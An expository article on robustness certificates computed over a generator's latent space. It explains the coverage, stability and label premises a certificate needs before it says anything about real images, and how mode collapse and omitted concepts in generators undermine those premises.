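# What robustness certificates over a generator's latent space establish when the generator is imperfect

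## What a latent-space certificate is

A latent-space certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the required output on every input that a second network, a generator, can produce from a chosen region of its own input space. The idea comes from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove properties of trained networks instead of estimating them from tests. Most proofs in the field concern tiny changes to the pixels of one test image. Around 2019, researchers began putting generators in front of the network to cover changes that are hard to describe pixel by pixel, such as a head turning or rain starting to fall.

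### Proofs over small pixel balls

The network to be certified is usually a classifier, f, which takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set. The image is given to f as a list of numbers, 3,072 of them for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Classifiers that do very well on test images can still mislabel an image when someone changes these numbers by amounts too small for the eye to notice. An image changed in this way so that f mislabels it is called an adversarial example.

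Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, since there are too many possible alterations to try. A certificate rules them out for one image at a time. The pixel ball of radius r around an image x is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from x by more than r (with this measure of distance, the ball is a cube). The certificate is a proof that f gives the correct label on the whole ball. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks trained with such proofs in mind. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.54% of the test images correctly. For 66.04% of the test images, a verifier could also certify the ball of radius 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale. A network trained for a radius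 of 8/255 labelled 57.19% correctly, and 35.49% could also be certified at that radius.

Those radii are small and cannot grow much. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every image lies within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey. At r = 0.5, the balls around a cat and a lorry therefore both contain the same grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels. When a dark-haired head turns against a white wall, many pixels change by more than 0.5, so the turned head lies outside any ball that a verifier could hope to certify. The balls that can be certified contain mostly faint noise. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) similarly object that balls extending equally in all directions mostly cover changes that don't occur in reality. Their method uses no generator and instead shapes the region by the differences among an image's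 nearest neighbours in the data.

Another remedy is to write the change down as a formula. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) did this with hand-written layers in front of the classifier. This works for rotating a picture in its own plane, but nobody has a formula for opening a person's eyes, so researchers use generators for changes like that.

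### Generators and the joined network

A generator G takes a list of numbers, the latent vector z, and returns an image G(z). The latent space is the set of all latent vectors, and nearby vectors usually give similar images. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, G trains against a second network that learns to distinguish G's images from real ones. After training, G can turn a randomly drawn z into a new image, but a plain GAN includes no method for computing the latent vector of a given image.

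A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which maps a real image to a latent vector (strictly, to a narrow distribution of them), and a decoder, which serves as G and maps latent vectors to images. The model is trained to reconstruct images faithfully and to keep the encodings close to a simple bell-shaped distribution.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. In its basic form, the starting noise has as many dimensions as the finished image and the same large network runs at every step, which makes the model hard to include in a proof.

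Connecting the output of G to the input of f gives a single network that maps z to f(G(z)), and a verifier can treat it like any other network. A latent region Z is a set of latent vectors, and the generated set G(Z) is all the images that G makes from them. A latent-space certificate is a proof that f(G(z)) is the required output for every z in Z. The generated set is infinite, but a few coordinates describe the region it comes from. Some generators also take a source image, as in the learned perturbation sets of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), where G turns one picture into variants of it.

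Joined networks are now routinely used to test verifiers. Three of the 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition use them, including one in which a generator replaces the camera of a taxiing aircraft. In another, G generates an image of the road ahead with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The joined network has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays near the requested distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools each proved the property in 8 of the 21 problems, found counterexamples in 12 and left one undecided.

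Most of these tools work by bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for every input and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If the final ranges exclude every wrong output, the property is proved. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, with a and b each between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the range −1 to 2, but if a and b are always equal, the true range is only 0 to 1. This overestimate grows through later layers. Any property the method proves is therefore true, barring bugs and rounding errors, but loose ranges can prevent it from proving some true properties. Better tools track linear relations between neurons, and when the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into parts and bound each one separately.

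### Along a line between two photographs

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as latent vectors e₁ and e₂. Their latent region was the line segment between these vectors, which consists of all points e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) with α from 0 to 1. Decoded in order, the points show a head turning from one side to the other. The network under test detected 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". None of them depends on pose, so all 40 predictions should stay the same along the segment.

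The usual bounding methods could prove nothing here because they enclose the set of images in a convex shape, which contains every mixture of its members. Any such shape around the turning head also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, a nonsensical double exposure. Mirman and colleagues instead represented the path as a chain of short straight pieces. In the networks they used, each layer bends a piece only at points the verifier can compute, so the verifier cuts the piece there and propagates the resulting parts exactly. The number of pieces can grow very large, so to limit it the verifier encloses some short neighbouring pieces in boxes and propagates the boxes with interval arithmetic.

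With this method they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay constant through the whole turn. In a second test they moved an encoding in the direction that adds a mustache, and proved that 30 of the 40 stay constant. These certificates are deterministic, which means they hold at every point of the segment.

The detector's answer for "no beard" did not stay constant, and for such cases the same method gives a probabilistic bound. Each piece of the chain has a weight equal to its share of the original segment. The weights of the pieces that certainly give the right answer add up to a lower bound, and adding the weights of the pieces that might give it yields an upper bound. For "no beard" the bounds were 0.83522 and 0.83528. The bounds are certain, but the property is probabilistic because it is the share of one latent segment on which the detector keeps its answer, not the chance that the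 detector is right about a face encountered in the street.

Mirman and colleagues also noted that such a proof concerns a pair of networks. Someone who trusts the generator can use it to check the detector, and vice versa. A reader who trusts neither learns only how far the two agree. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve.

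A line is also a thin region, so one certificate for turning the head and another for adding a mustache do not together cover a turned head with a mustache. A box in latent space, like the one in the road benchmark, includes such combinations because it lets several coordinates vary at once, but certifying it takes more computation.

### Around one image, or over everything the generator makes

A different sort of probabilistic certificate comes from randomized smoothing, in which one adds random noise to an input many times and lets f vote. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add the noise to the latent vector. If the two leading labels have probabilities p_A and p_B under noise of size σ, the winner cannot change within a latent distance of

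R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.13. In practice one estimates the probabilities from a finite number of votes, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. It also applies to the voting procedure and not to f itself, and that procedure takes a latent vector as its input, so anyone who wants to use it on a photograph must first find a latent vector for the photograph. Zhang and colleagues expressly claim no universal guarantee of robustness.

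All the certificates so far are local, in that they start from one image or one pair. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, wanted a global claim, about all real images of a category, and used a generator to stand for "all real images". They train one generator G_c for each category c, so the correct label comes from the choice of generator. The classifier f is then globally robust, with latent radius r and failure share δ, if for every category

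P( f(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ within r of z ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with z drawn at random from the generator's usual distribution. In words: pick a latent vector at random, and with probability at least 1 − δ every latent vector near it gives an image that f labels correctly.

Checking this requires a local proof for each of many random z. Ten thousand samples estimate the probability to within about 0.01, but at a minute per proof they would take a week for a single classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta judged this too slow for comparing many classifiers, so they searched for counterexamples instead and found them in under a minute.

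They did measure a weaper property, the share of generated digits that f labels correctly, without considering a neighbourhood around each digit. Their smallest classifier scored 99.79% on the ordinary test set of handwritten digits. It scored 98.89% on digits from one GAN and 92.82% on digits from a second GAN, whose training digits they had also rotated, sheared and shifted. The choice of generator can therefore affect the score considerably. In another experiment, they trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger collection and got much the same scores from both. This is somewhat reassuring, but two generators with the same design and data source may well fail to generate the same kinds of image.

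Fijalkow and Gupta explicitly assume that the generators produce a wide variety of images, that nearly all of these are realistic, and that small moves in latent space make small changes to the image. To test realism, they showed 100 generated digits to five people. Ninety-six were correctly identified, and the other four were malformed or misread.

### Named changes as latent directions

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object to segments between two photographs because the second photograph may not exist, and a path between two views of a face may change the person's gender along the way. Their system, GCert, looks for latent directions that each change one thing. It measures how every pixel responds to a small step in every latent coordinate, discards the noise in those responses, and extracts a set of perpendicular directions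 from the rest, about 35 for high-resolution faces. GCert handles each change of weather or artistic style with a separate generator, which has an input that sets the strength of the change.

GCert also retrains G with an extra penalty so that the picture changes gradually as z moves. Opening the eyes by any amount up to a chosen maximum then corresponds to a segment from z in the "eyes" direction, which an existing verifier can check.

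Yuan and colleagues give a useful lemma that the whole procedure is sound exactly when both the verifier and the latent segment are sound. A segment is sound if it misses none of the changed images. They argue that the gradual-change property ensures this, and in 10,000 sampled checks on shifts, rotations, scalings and shearings, the images always stayed within the intended range.

But Yuan and colleagues define a changed image as whatever G produces when z moves in a given direction. A real photograph of the same person with closed eyes counts only if G produces it, and neither the lemma nor the checks provide evidence about whether it does. They do say that GCert cannot certify a kind of change absent from G's training data, and they leave users to supply the missing data.

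A certificate may not cover even the photograph it starts from. The path of the turning head begins at the decoded copy of that photograph, and unless the copy is perfect, the original is not in the generated set. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this problem by attaching an invertible encoder to the classifier's own intermediate features, so the proof covers the original image without running through a decoder. Still, a deployed classifier will mostly receive images that no generator made and no encoder saw beforehand, which leaves the question of what a valid proof about every image in G(Z) implies for them.

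## The premises that carry a proof from generated inputs to real ones

On its own, a latent-space certificate implies nothing about an image that no generator made. It needs further premises that connect the generated set to real inputs. For a single class y, three premises are enough:

1. Certificate: f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z.
2. Coverage: every real input in scope with true label y lies within a distance ε of some member of G(Z).
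3. Stability: f does not change its answer within ε of any generated input, so f(x) = f(G(z)) whenever z is in Z and ‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ ε.

Then f gives the right answer on every real input x in scope with true label y. For any such x, some z in Z satisfies ‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ ε by coverage, so f(x) = f(G(z)) by stability, and f(G(z)) = y by the certificate.

### How hard each premise is to support

Verifiers now routinely prove the certificate premise, but it can be weaker than it seems. In the road benchmark of the 2026 competition, the second network outputs both a distance estimate and a score for how real the image looks. The property that Ladner and colleagues describe restricts only the distance estimate, so it could hold for images that look nothing like a road.

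Stability is also a claim about known networks, so a verifier can try to prove it too. To do so, we add one noise input per pixel to the joined network, and the verifier must show that f(G(z) + δ) = y for every z in Z and every noise pattern δ of size at most ε. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which replaced a controller's camera with a generator, left this combination of latent changes and pixel noise to future work. A failed proof attempt does not show that stability is false, since an input without a certificate may still be safe, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

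Coverage is harder to establish because it is a claim about the world. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system might encounter. A verifier therefore has no formal set of real images to compare with G(Z), so coverage needs other evidence, such as a bound from the generator's training objective or measurements on held-out data. Mirman and colleagues speak of checking a detector with a trusted generator, and a large part of trusting the generator is assuming coverage.

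A larger ε makes the coverage premise easier to satisfy and the stability premise harder. Even at 8/255, the larger of the two CIFAR-10 radii from the 2026 competition, coverage would be hard for a generator to satisfy, because every real image would need a generated image within eight brightness steps of it at every pixel.

The two premises must also use compatible measures of distance. The 2021 controller work measured the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest generator output, while most pixel-ball proofs limit the largest change in any one pixel. This combination is safe, since two images within Euclidean distance ε differ by at most ε in each pixel. For CIFAR-10, the reverse combination would need a Euclidean proof with a radius of about 55ε, because two images that differ by ε in all 3,072 values are √3072 · ε apart.

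### When nobody knows the label

The conclusion above rules out that f misses a member of class y, but f may still label other inputs as y. For example, a classifier that labels every input "stop sign" recognises every stop sign, satisfies the certificate premise for any generator, and is stable at any ε.

A deployed classifier receives an input x without a label, and the user wants to know whether the answer is right. Coverage then gives way to a fact about one input, namely that this x lies within ε of G(Z). One might establish it by having the generator try to reconstruct x. Together with the certificate and stability, this fact implies that f(x) = y, but the user could have learned that by running f. The argument needs a fourth premise:

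4. Label: every input that the system may meet within ε of G(Z) has true label y.

With it, f(x) = y and the true label is y, so f is right about x.

The label premise follows from the first three if they hold for every class, each with its own generator and region. Suppose a real cat lay within ε of the generated lorries. The premises for lorries would imply that f outputs "lorry" for it, and the premises for cats would imply that f outputs "cat", but f cannot output both. This argument requires full coverage of every class. People check single inputs because they cannot claim full coverage, so they have to support the label premise separately.

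In this form, one can also prove stability around the received input x instead of around every generated input, because the distance from x to G(z) is the same in both directions. This symmetry can fail outside images. For example, if the permitted change to a text is inserting a word, the reverse change is deleting one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains that a proof around a received input must then cover the reverse change.

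A classifier can be provably stable even when the label premise fails. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a certificate for 87% of the test images at radius 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They edited 100 test digits within that radius so that people would read a different digit. An automated method succeeded on 37% of them and hand editing on 88%. On the hand-edited digits, the classifier agreed with human readers only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original label, as the certificate guaranteed. At radius 0.3, hand editing worked on only 26%. These balls surround real digits rather than generated ones, but the label premise concerns the same kind of ball, and it too is more likely to hold when ε is small.

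One possible solution is a distance measure under which two inputs of the same class are always closer than two of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since looking up the nearest labelled example would then classify every input correctly. The label premise is weaker, requiring only that no other class comes within ε of one generated set.

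For photographs, there is evidence at much smaller radii. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an attack on a strong CIFAR-10 network within the standard benchmark's limits. The network withstood the attack on 7,371 of 10,000 images. People could not reliably recognise the labelled class in 727 of the other 2,629 altered images. For 39% of those 727, most people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. Some of the photographs may have been hard to recognise before the attack, but the label premise probably already fails for a few per cent of images at commonly used radii.

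### A worked example on a number line

Suppose every input is a single number. The real inputs of class A fill the intervals [0, 1] and [1.5, 2], those of class B start at 3, and there are no other real inputs. The generator returns its latent number unchanged, G(z) = z, so the generated set is Z. The classifier f outputs A below 1.3 and B from 1.3 upwards, so it misclassifies all of [1.5, 2].

Suppose the developer has only seen data from the first interval and chooses Z = [0, 1.2]. The certificate holds, since f outputs A on the whole region, but coverage fails because the real input 2 is 0.8 away from the nearest generated one. A larger ε does not help, because coverage requires ε to be at least 0.8, while stability requires it to be below 0.1, since f's output changes at 1.3. The classifier therefore gets a whole cluster of real inputs wrong despite the valid certificate.

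With Z = [0, 2], the verifier finds the problem, but it may report any point from 1.3 to 2 as its counterexample. If it reports 1.4, the developer can truthfully say that no such input exists, but it would be wrong to conclude that f has no problem.

An example with Z = [0, 1.9] and ε = 0.1, where coverage holds, shows what stability contributes. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1.95 passes the certificate but violates stability, because it changes its answer within 0.1 of the generated input 1.9. It is wrong on the real inputs from 1.95 to 2. A classifier that switches at 2.5 satisfies all the premises, including the one about labels, and makes no mistakes on real inputs.

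Now let Z = [0, 3.2], with A still the required answer. This region contains real members of B, so a correct classifier fails. A classifier f that switches at 3.3 passes, and with ε = 0.05 it also satisfies coverage and stability. The conclusion about class A is true, since f answers A for every real member of A. But f also answers A for the unlabeled input 3.1, which lies in the generated set and belongs to B, and only the label premise rules out this error.

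Another classifier switches at 2.5 but also outputs B on the open interval (1.2, 1.3), which contains no real inputs. It classifies every real input correctly, yet with Z = [0, 2] the verifier will report a counterexample such as 1.25. This is a false alarm, provided inputs between 1.2 and 1.3 are impossible and not just absent from the data the developer collected.

### Missing inputs and surplus inputs

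The proof does not cover a real input that is missing from the generated set and has no generated neighbour close enough, so f may be wrong there despite a valid certificate. The generator may also produce surplus inputs, which resemble no real input. The verifier must check these too, but they can't invalidate what the proof establishes about the other inputs, because a proof that holds on a region holds on every part of it. Surplus inputs mostly cause false alarms. The exception is a generated input that resembles a real one with a different true label, as in the region that ran up to 3.2, where f can pass the test only by making a mistake.

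Yuan and colleagues draw the same distinction for latent segments. Besides soundness, they define completeness, which means that a segment contains only changed images. An incomplete segment can make a safe network fail verification, but it does not make an unsafe one pass. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore treats a failed proof as a possible hint that the generator had too little training data in some region. If the proof succeeds, the generator describes a large class of inputs on which the network is robust, and how useful that is depends on the generator's quality.

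False alarms also cause problems. Fijalkow and Gupta concluded from their test with human readers that a classifier needs a score of 96% on generated digits to match human perception, and that 89% is arguably enough. Such a threshold is sensible for a score, but a classifier that scores 96% may have made its errors on well-formed digits. A deterministic certificate allows no errors, so one malformed digit generated from Z can block it. The developer will then be tempted to shrink Z until the proof succeeds. In the number-line example, shrinking Z from [0, 2] to [0, 1.2] makes the proof succeed, but it also excludes the real errors from the check.

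The training method influences whether a generator tends to miss real data or produce unrealistic images. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explain in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that maximum likelihood, the traditional objective, penalizes a generator very heavily for giving almost no probability to some of the real data, but hardly at all for producing fake-looking images. Swapping the two distributions in its formula swaps the penalties, and the original GAN objective is a symmetric compromise. They also mention a conjecture that GANs produce realistic images because they moved away from maximum likelihood. If that is right, the move made generators less suitable for certificates, because leaving out real images harms a certificate more than adding unrealistic ones.

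### Error rates instead of every input

Many safety claims concern rates, and a version of the argument for these needs neither coverage nor stability. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits in which a company evaluates its model on many generated records and an auditor re-evaluates a few of them. To tell true claims from claims that are off by a margin g, the company needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only on the order of 1/g.

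The audit establishes a rate on generated records. To transfer it to real ones, they use the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that the distributions give to any one event. If this distance is at most τ, then for every event E, such as "f gives a wrong answer",

|P_real(E) − P_G(E)| ≤ τ.

By the definition of τ, if the audit shows an error rate of at most 1.5% on generated records and τ is 0.01, the real error rate is at most 2.5%. The records must include the true label so that errors can be counted, and τ must therefore bound the mismatch between labelled records, not just between images. Otherwise a generator that produces perfect images with wrong labels would satisfy the bound.

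The result describes only average behavior. Real inputs with a total probability of τ may be missing from the generated data, and f may be wrong on all of them. For a system that processes a million images a day, τ = 0.01 means this could happen on 10,000 images a day. Couteau and colleagues note that their robustness audit also measures an average, taken over the perturbations the generator draws, and does not guarantee robustness to the worst one.

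Rates within a group are more fragile. Let C be the event that a record belongs to the group, and let β be the group's share of the generated data, with β greater than τ. The real share is then at least β − τ. The error rate within the group is P(E and C) divided by P(C), and each of these two probabilities can shift by τ. Adding the effects of both shifts gives

|P_real(E | C) − P_G(E | C)| ≤ 2τ / (β − τ).

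With τ = 0.01 and a group that makes up a fifth of the data, the bound is 0.02/0.19, or about 10.5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 2%, it is 0.02/0.01, or 200 percentage points, which rules nothing out because two rates can't differ by more than 100. A lemma in *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), a paper on learning logical formulas, gives a slightly sharper bound of 2τ/β, but for the smaller group this is exactly 100 points and still rules nothing out.

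The best possible bound is τ/β, which gives 5 points for the larger group and 50 for the smaller. A 50-point difference occurs if f makes no errors on the generated members of the small group and the real data differ only in that half of the group consists of inputs that f gets wrong. That half is 1% of all records, so the total variation distance is 0.01, but the group's error rate rises from 0 to 50%. Couteau and colleagues warn that synthetic data may represent minorities and other sparse regions poorly, so any mismatch may well be concentrated in groups like this one.

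They also state that their protocols do not supply τ, and that estimating it is a separate problem that may take a great many samples. *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (2026) describes an audit on fresh data for one kind of generator. If the audit is inconclusive, it returns the bound τ ≤ 1, which always holds.

### Why total variation is often useless for generators

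For a typical image generator, the true value is also 1. The generator gives probability 1 to the event that an image is an exact output of G. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if G consists of the usual layers and its latent space has fewer dimensions than the image space, all its outputs lie on thin surfaces with no volume, like sheets of paper in a room. Real photographs contain a little independent noise in every pixel, which spreads them through the full image space. The probability that one of them lies exactly on these surfaces is 0, so the two distributions differ by 1 on this event, however good the generated pictures look. Image files store brightness in discrete steps, so for actual files the difference is slightly below 1, but this makes no practical difference.

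The bound remains uninformative even if real images, apart from the noise, also lie on a thin surface. Unless the two surfaces coincide over some stretch, they meet as two crossing sheets do, along a line that has no area on either sheet. Arjovsky and Bottou also tested the separation by training a GAN for up to 25 passes through its data, freezing it, and training a new network to distinguish its images from real ones. The new network sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 training steps. If such a network is right 99% of the time on an even mixture of fresh real and generated images, τ is at least 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98.

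With τ = 1, the bound allows any error rate on real images, including the one measured on generated data, so none of this means that f does badly on real images.

Adding random noise to every generated pixel gives the outputs some volume and so can bring τ below 1, but the amounts involved are large. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) cites work in which the best noise level for maximum likelihood was about 0.1 per pixel, or 25 brightness steps, and remarks that researchers leave this noise out when they show their samples. A certificate would have to include it, and 25 steps is about three times the larger radius that the CIFAR-10 verifiers handle.

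A measure that takes distance into account avoids the problem. In an example from the same paper, the real data lie on a vertical line in the plane, and the generated data lie on a parallel line shifted sideways by θ. The total variation distance is 1 for any nonzero shift, however small. The earth-mover distance, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, equals the size of the shift. Coverage also holds with ε equal to the size of the shift. So if θ is 0.001 and f is stable within 0.001 of the generated line, the argument from the start of this section works even though τ is 1.

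The earth-mover distance W is an average, so a value of 0.001 may mean that every real input is 0.001 away from its generated partner, or that one in a thousand is a full unit away. If Z contains every latent vector the generator draws, at most a share W/ε of the real inputs lies farther than ε from the generated set. If W compares real and generated inputs within one class, the two-line proof still works for the remaining inputs. With W = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, f is then right on at least 95% of the real inputs of that class. The bound does not identify the other 5%, which may all be inputs of one kind.

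## Real inputs the generator cannot produce

A coverage failure is a real input in scope that lies farther than ε from every member of G(Z). Either no latent vector produces an output within ε of it, or only latent vectors outside Z do. How often the generator produces an image doesn't affect coverage, because the proof covers every output from Z, including those that a random draw would almost never yield. Most tests of generators do depend on frequency, because they use random samples.

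The most common quality score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is a test of this kind. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and covariance of these features between generated and real images. A score of 0 is a perfect match. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) computed FID for random samples of real photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. A sample of 10,000, less than 1% of the collection, scored 4.13. A sample of 50,000 scored 0.85, better than nearly all the generators they tested. A program that only replayed 50,000 stored photographs could therefore get an excellent score.

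FID does rise when whole classes are missing. It went from 0.76 to 7.80 when the photographs came from only 500 of the 1,000 classes. But BigGAN, an older GAN that generates all 1,000 classes, scores 6.67. A score of about 7 could therefore mean that half the classes are missing or just that the pictures look somewhat wrong.

### Too few latent dimensions

The outputs of a generator built from the usual layers form a surface with at most as many dimensions as its latent space. If real inputs vary in more dimensions than that, the generator must miss some of the variation. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) proves that more training data cannot fix this. For any number of training examples, there is some larger number for which even the best such generator is farther from its examples on average.

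A simple case gives an idea of how large the error becomes, which the theorem leaves open. Suppose the real inputs fill a square with sides of length 1, and the generator has one latent coordinate, so its outputs form a curve. The points within 0.01 of a curve of length L have an area of at most about 0.02L, so a curve that passes within 0.01 of every real input must be at least about 50 long. If the real inputs instead filled a cube with sides of length 1, the curve would have to be over 3,000 long.

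The road benchmark from the 2026 competition uses four latent numbers to represent everything about the surroundings. If these can't represent a wet road or a dirty lens, the certificate doesn't cover either. Each generated picture may still look flawless, and the gap will show up in FID only if the missing variation noticeably shifts the mean or covariance of the features.

### Why GANs drop whole kinds of image

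Mode collapse can occur even when the latent space is large enough, and the GAN objective explains why. In the notation of Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, the objective is

L = E_z[ f(D(G(z))) ] + E_x[ f(−D(x)) ],

where z is a random latent vector, x is a random real image, and f is here an increasing function, not the classifier. The discriminator D gives high scores to images that appear generated. Training adjusts D to raise L and G to lower it. Real images occur only in the second term, which does not contain G. The generator is therefore rewarded for fooling the discriminator with the images it makes, and pays no direct penalty for a real image that it never makes.

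The discriminator can indirectly push G to cover all the real data. If the data contain cats and lorries but G makes only cats, a good discriminator learns that a cat is more likely to be generated than a lorry is. With an unlimited discriminator, the best G can do is reproduce the real distribution, but actual discriminators are finite. An earlier theorem shows that, for a discriminator of size n, the objective can be within a margin m of its best value even though G makes only on the order of (n log n)/m² different images. Arora and Zhang (2017) set out to test this theorem in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*

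Huang and colleagues describe how GAN training gets stuck. If a single boundary separates real from generated images, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, without spreading them over the real data. Their loss compares each generated image with a real one, so the boundary has to follow the real images everywhere. They tested both losses on Stacked MNIST, where each image contains three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A small GAN produced 693 of these with the classic loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss.

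A certificate over every output of the first GAN would imply nothing about the other 307 combinations. The second result is clearly better, but a combination such as 7-3-1 counts if the GAN produces one readable picture of it, whereas coverage requires a close match for every way of writing it.

### Counting distinct outputs

Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a GAN makes. In a group of only 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance that s random outputs are all different is about e^(−s²/2N). This equals one half when N = s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72s². So if half of all batches of 500 images contain a duplicate, N is about 180,000. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate s², which gives 250,000.

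A GAN can vary its outputs continuously, so exact duplicates hardly ever occur. Arora and Zhang therefore had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and judged by eye whether any pair showed the same image. For an early GAN design trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 were enough to find a duplicate, which corresponds to about 115,000 distinct faces. For a variant trained together with an encoder, it took batches of 1,000, or about 720,000 faces. On CIFAR-10, they tested the GAN that then had the best Inception Score, a measure of image quality. Duplicates appeared in batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. The figure for cars corresponds to about 1,800 distinct images, fewer than the 6,000 car photographs in the collection. The duplicates they checked were not copies of training images, so the problem was a lack of variety,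 not memorisation.

These GANs are long obsolete, but the limits of the test still matter. If one image made up 10% of the outputs, 20 draws would probably contain a duplicate even if the generator could also make billions of others, so a low count of distinct images doesn't prove that any particular image is missing from G(Z). Nor does a high count prove coverage, since a generator could produce a million different images of aeroplanes in clear skies and none of aeroplanes in fog. Arora and Zhang also could not get a clear answer for variational autoencoders, because the generated faces were too blurry to compare.

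### Objects left out of the scene

A generator can also produce scenes of every kind but leave out some of the objects that belong in them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such omissions with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They compared 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms generated too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN, the newest of the three designs they tried on bedrooms, matched the object statistics of real pictures far better but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

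A low count could mean that people are rare in the generated set or that they are absent. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs with people in them and searched for the generator's best copy of each. Searching through the whole network proved too difficult, so they searched only for an input to its later layers. These layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so any image they cannot produce is also impossible for the generator. In the copies, large human figures were missing, with the building drawn neatly in their place. A failed search does not prove that the generator cannot produce these figures, but the same method reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so a fault in the search is a less likely explanation.

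Suppose f has to report whether anyone is standing in front of the church, and a verifier proves that it answers "nobody" on every generated picture. That answer may be correct for all of those pictures, but the certificate does not cover photographs that contain people. If a photograph contains a small distant figure, the nearest generated picture may show the same scene without the figure, and its true label would then be different. Bau and colleagues note that average visual quality remains high despite such omissions.

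*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to diffusion models, and from 336 kinds of object to 32,000 visual concepts extracted automatically from image features. Four models each generated an image from the caption of each of 10,000 photographs. All four omitted concepts more than they exaggerated them. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and rare concepts were suppressed most. Omissions in two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated strongly (r = 0.82), while the correlations with two other designs were about 0.4 to 0.5, so comparing two generators of the same design is a poor way to find omissions.

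That study would miss any concept that the feature network does not register, and the models it examined are now old. Still, *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls omission a persistent problem in a newer family of models. Its remedy acts on a signal inside the model that indicates a requested object is missing, but sometimes adds more of the object than the user asked for.

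### Cases that are rare in the data or absent from it

If the training data contain no overturned lorry, nothing in training leads the generator to produce one. FID cannot detect this gap because it compares the generated images with the same incomplete data. Finding such gaps requires information from outside the data, such as accident reports or a list of conditions the system must handle.

Generators also do poorly on cases that are present in the data but rare. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion on rare classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The generated images scored 0.70 for realism but 0.15 and 0.27 on two measures of how much of the real data they cover, where 1 is the best score. A new sampling method that uses an example image raised these two scores only to 0.19 and 0.31. These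 scores depend heavily on their settings, so the gap between realism and coverage is more informative than the exact numbers.

*Radial Tail Repair* (2026) finds that, for measurements with extreme values, ordinary diffusion and flow models, which both turn noise into data step by step, miss much of the far tail. Its proposed repair moves outlying samples after generation and recovers much of the missing tail. A certificate would have to treat the repair as part of G, because a proof about the unrepaired outputs does not cover the repaired ones.

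### Detail lost to compression and distillation

Many diffusion models generate a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The argument about later layers applies to the decoder too. If it can't draw small lettering, neither can the full model, however well the rest of the model works. The certificate then doesn't cover inputs in which the lettering decides the label. This failure may barely change FID, because FID's features summarise the whole picture.

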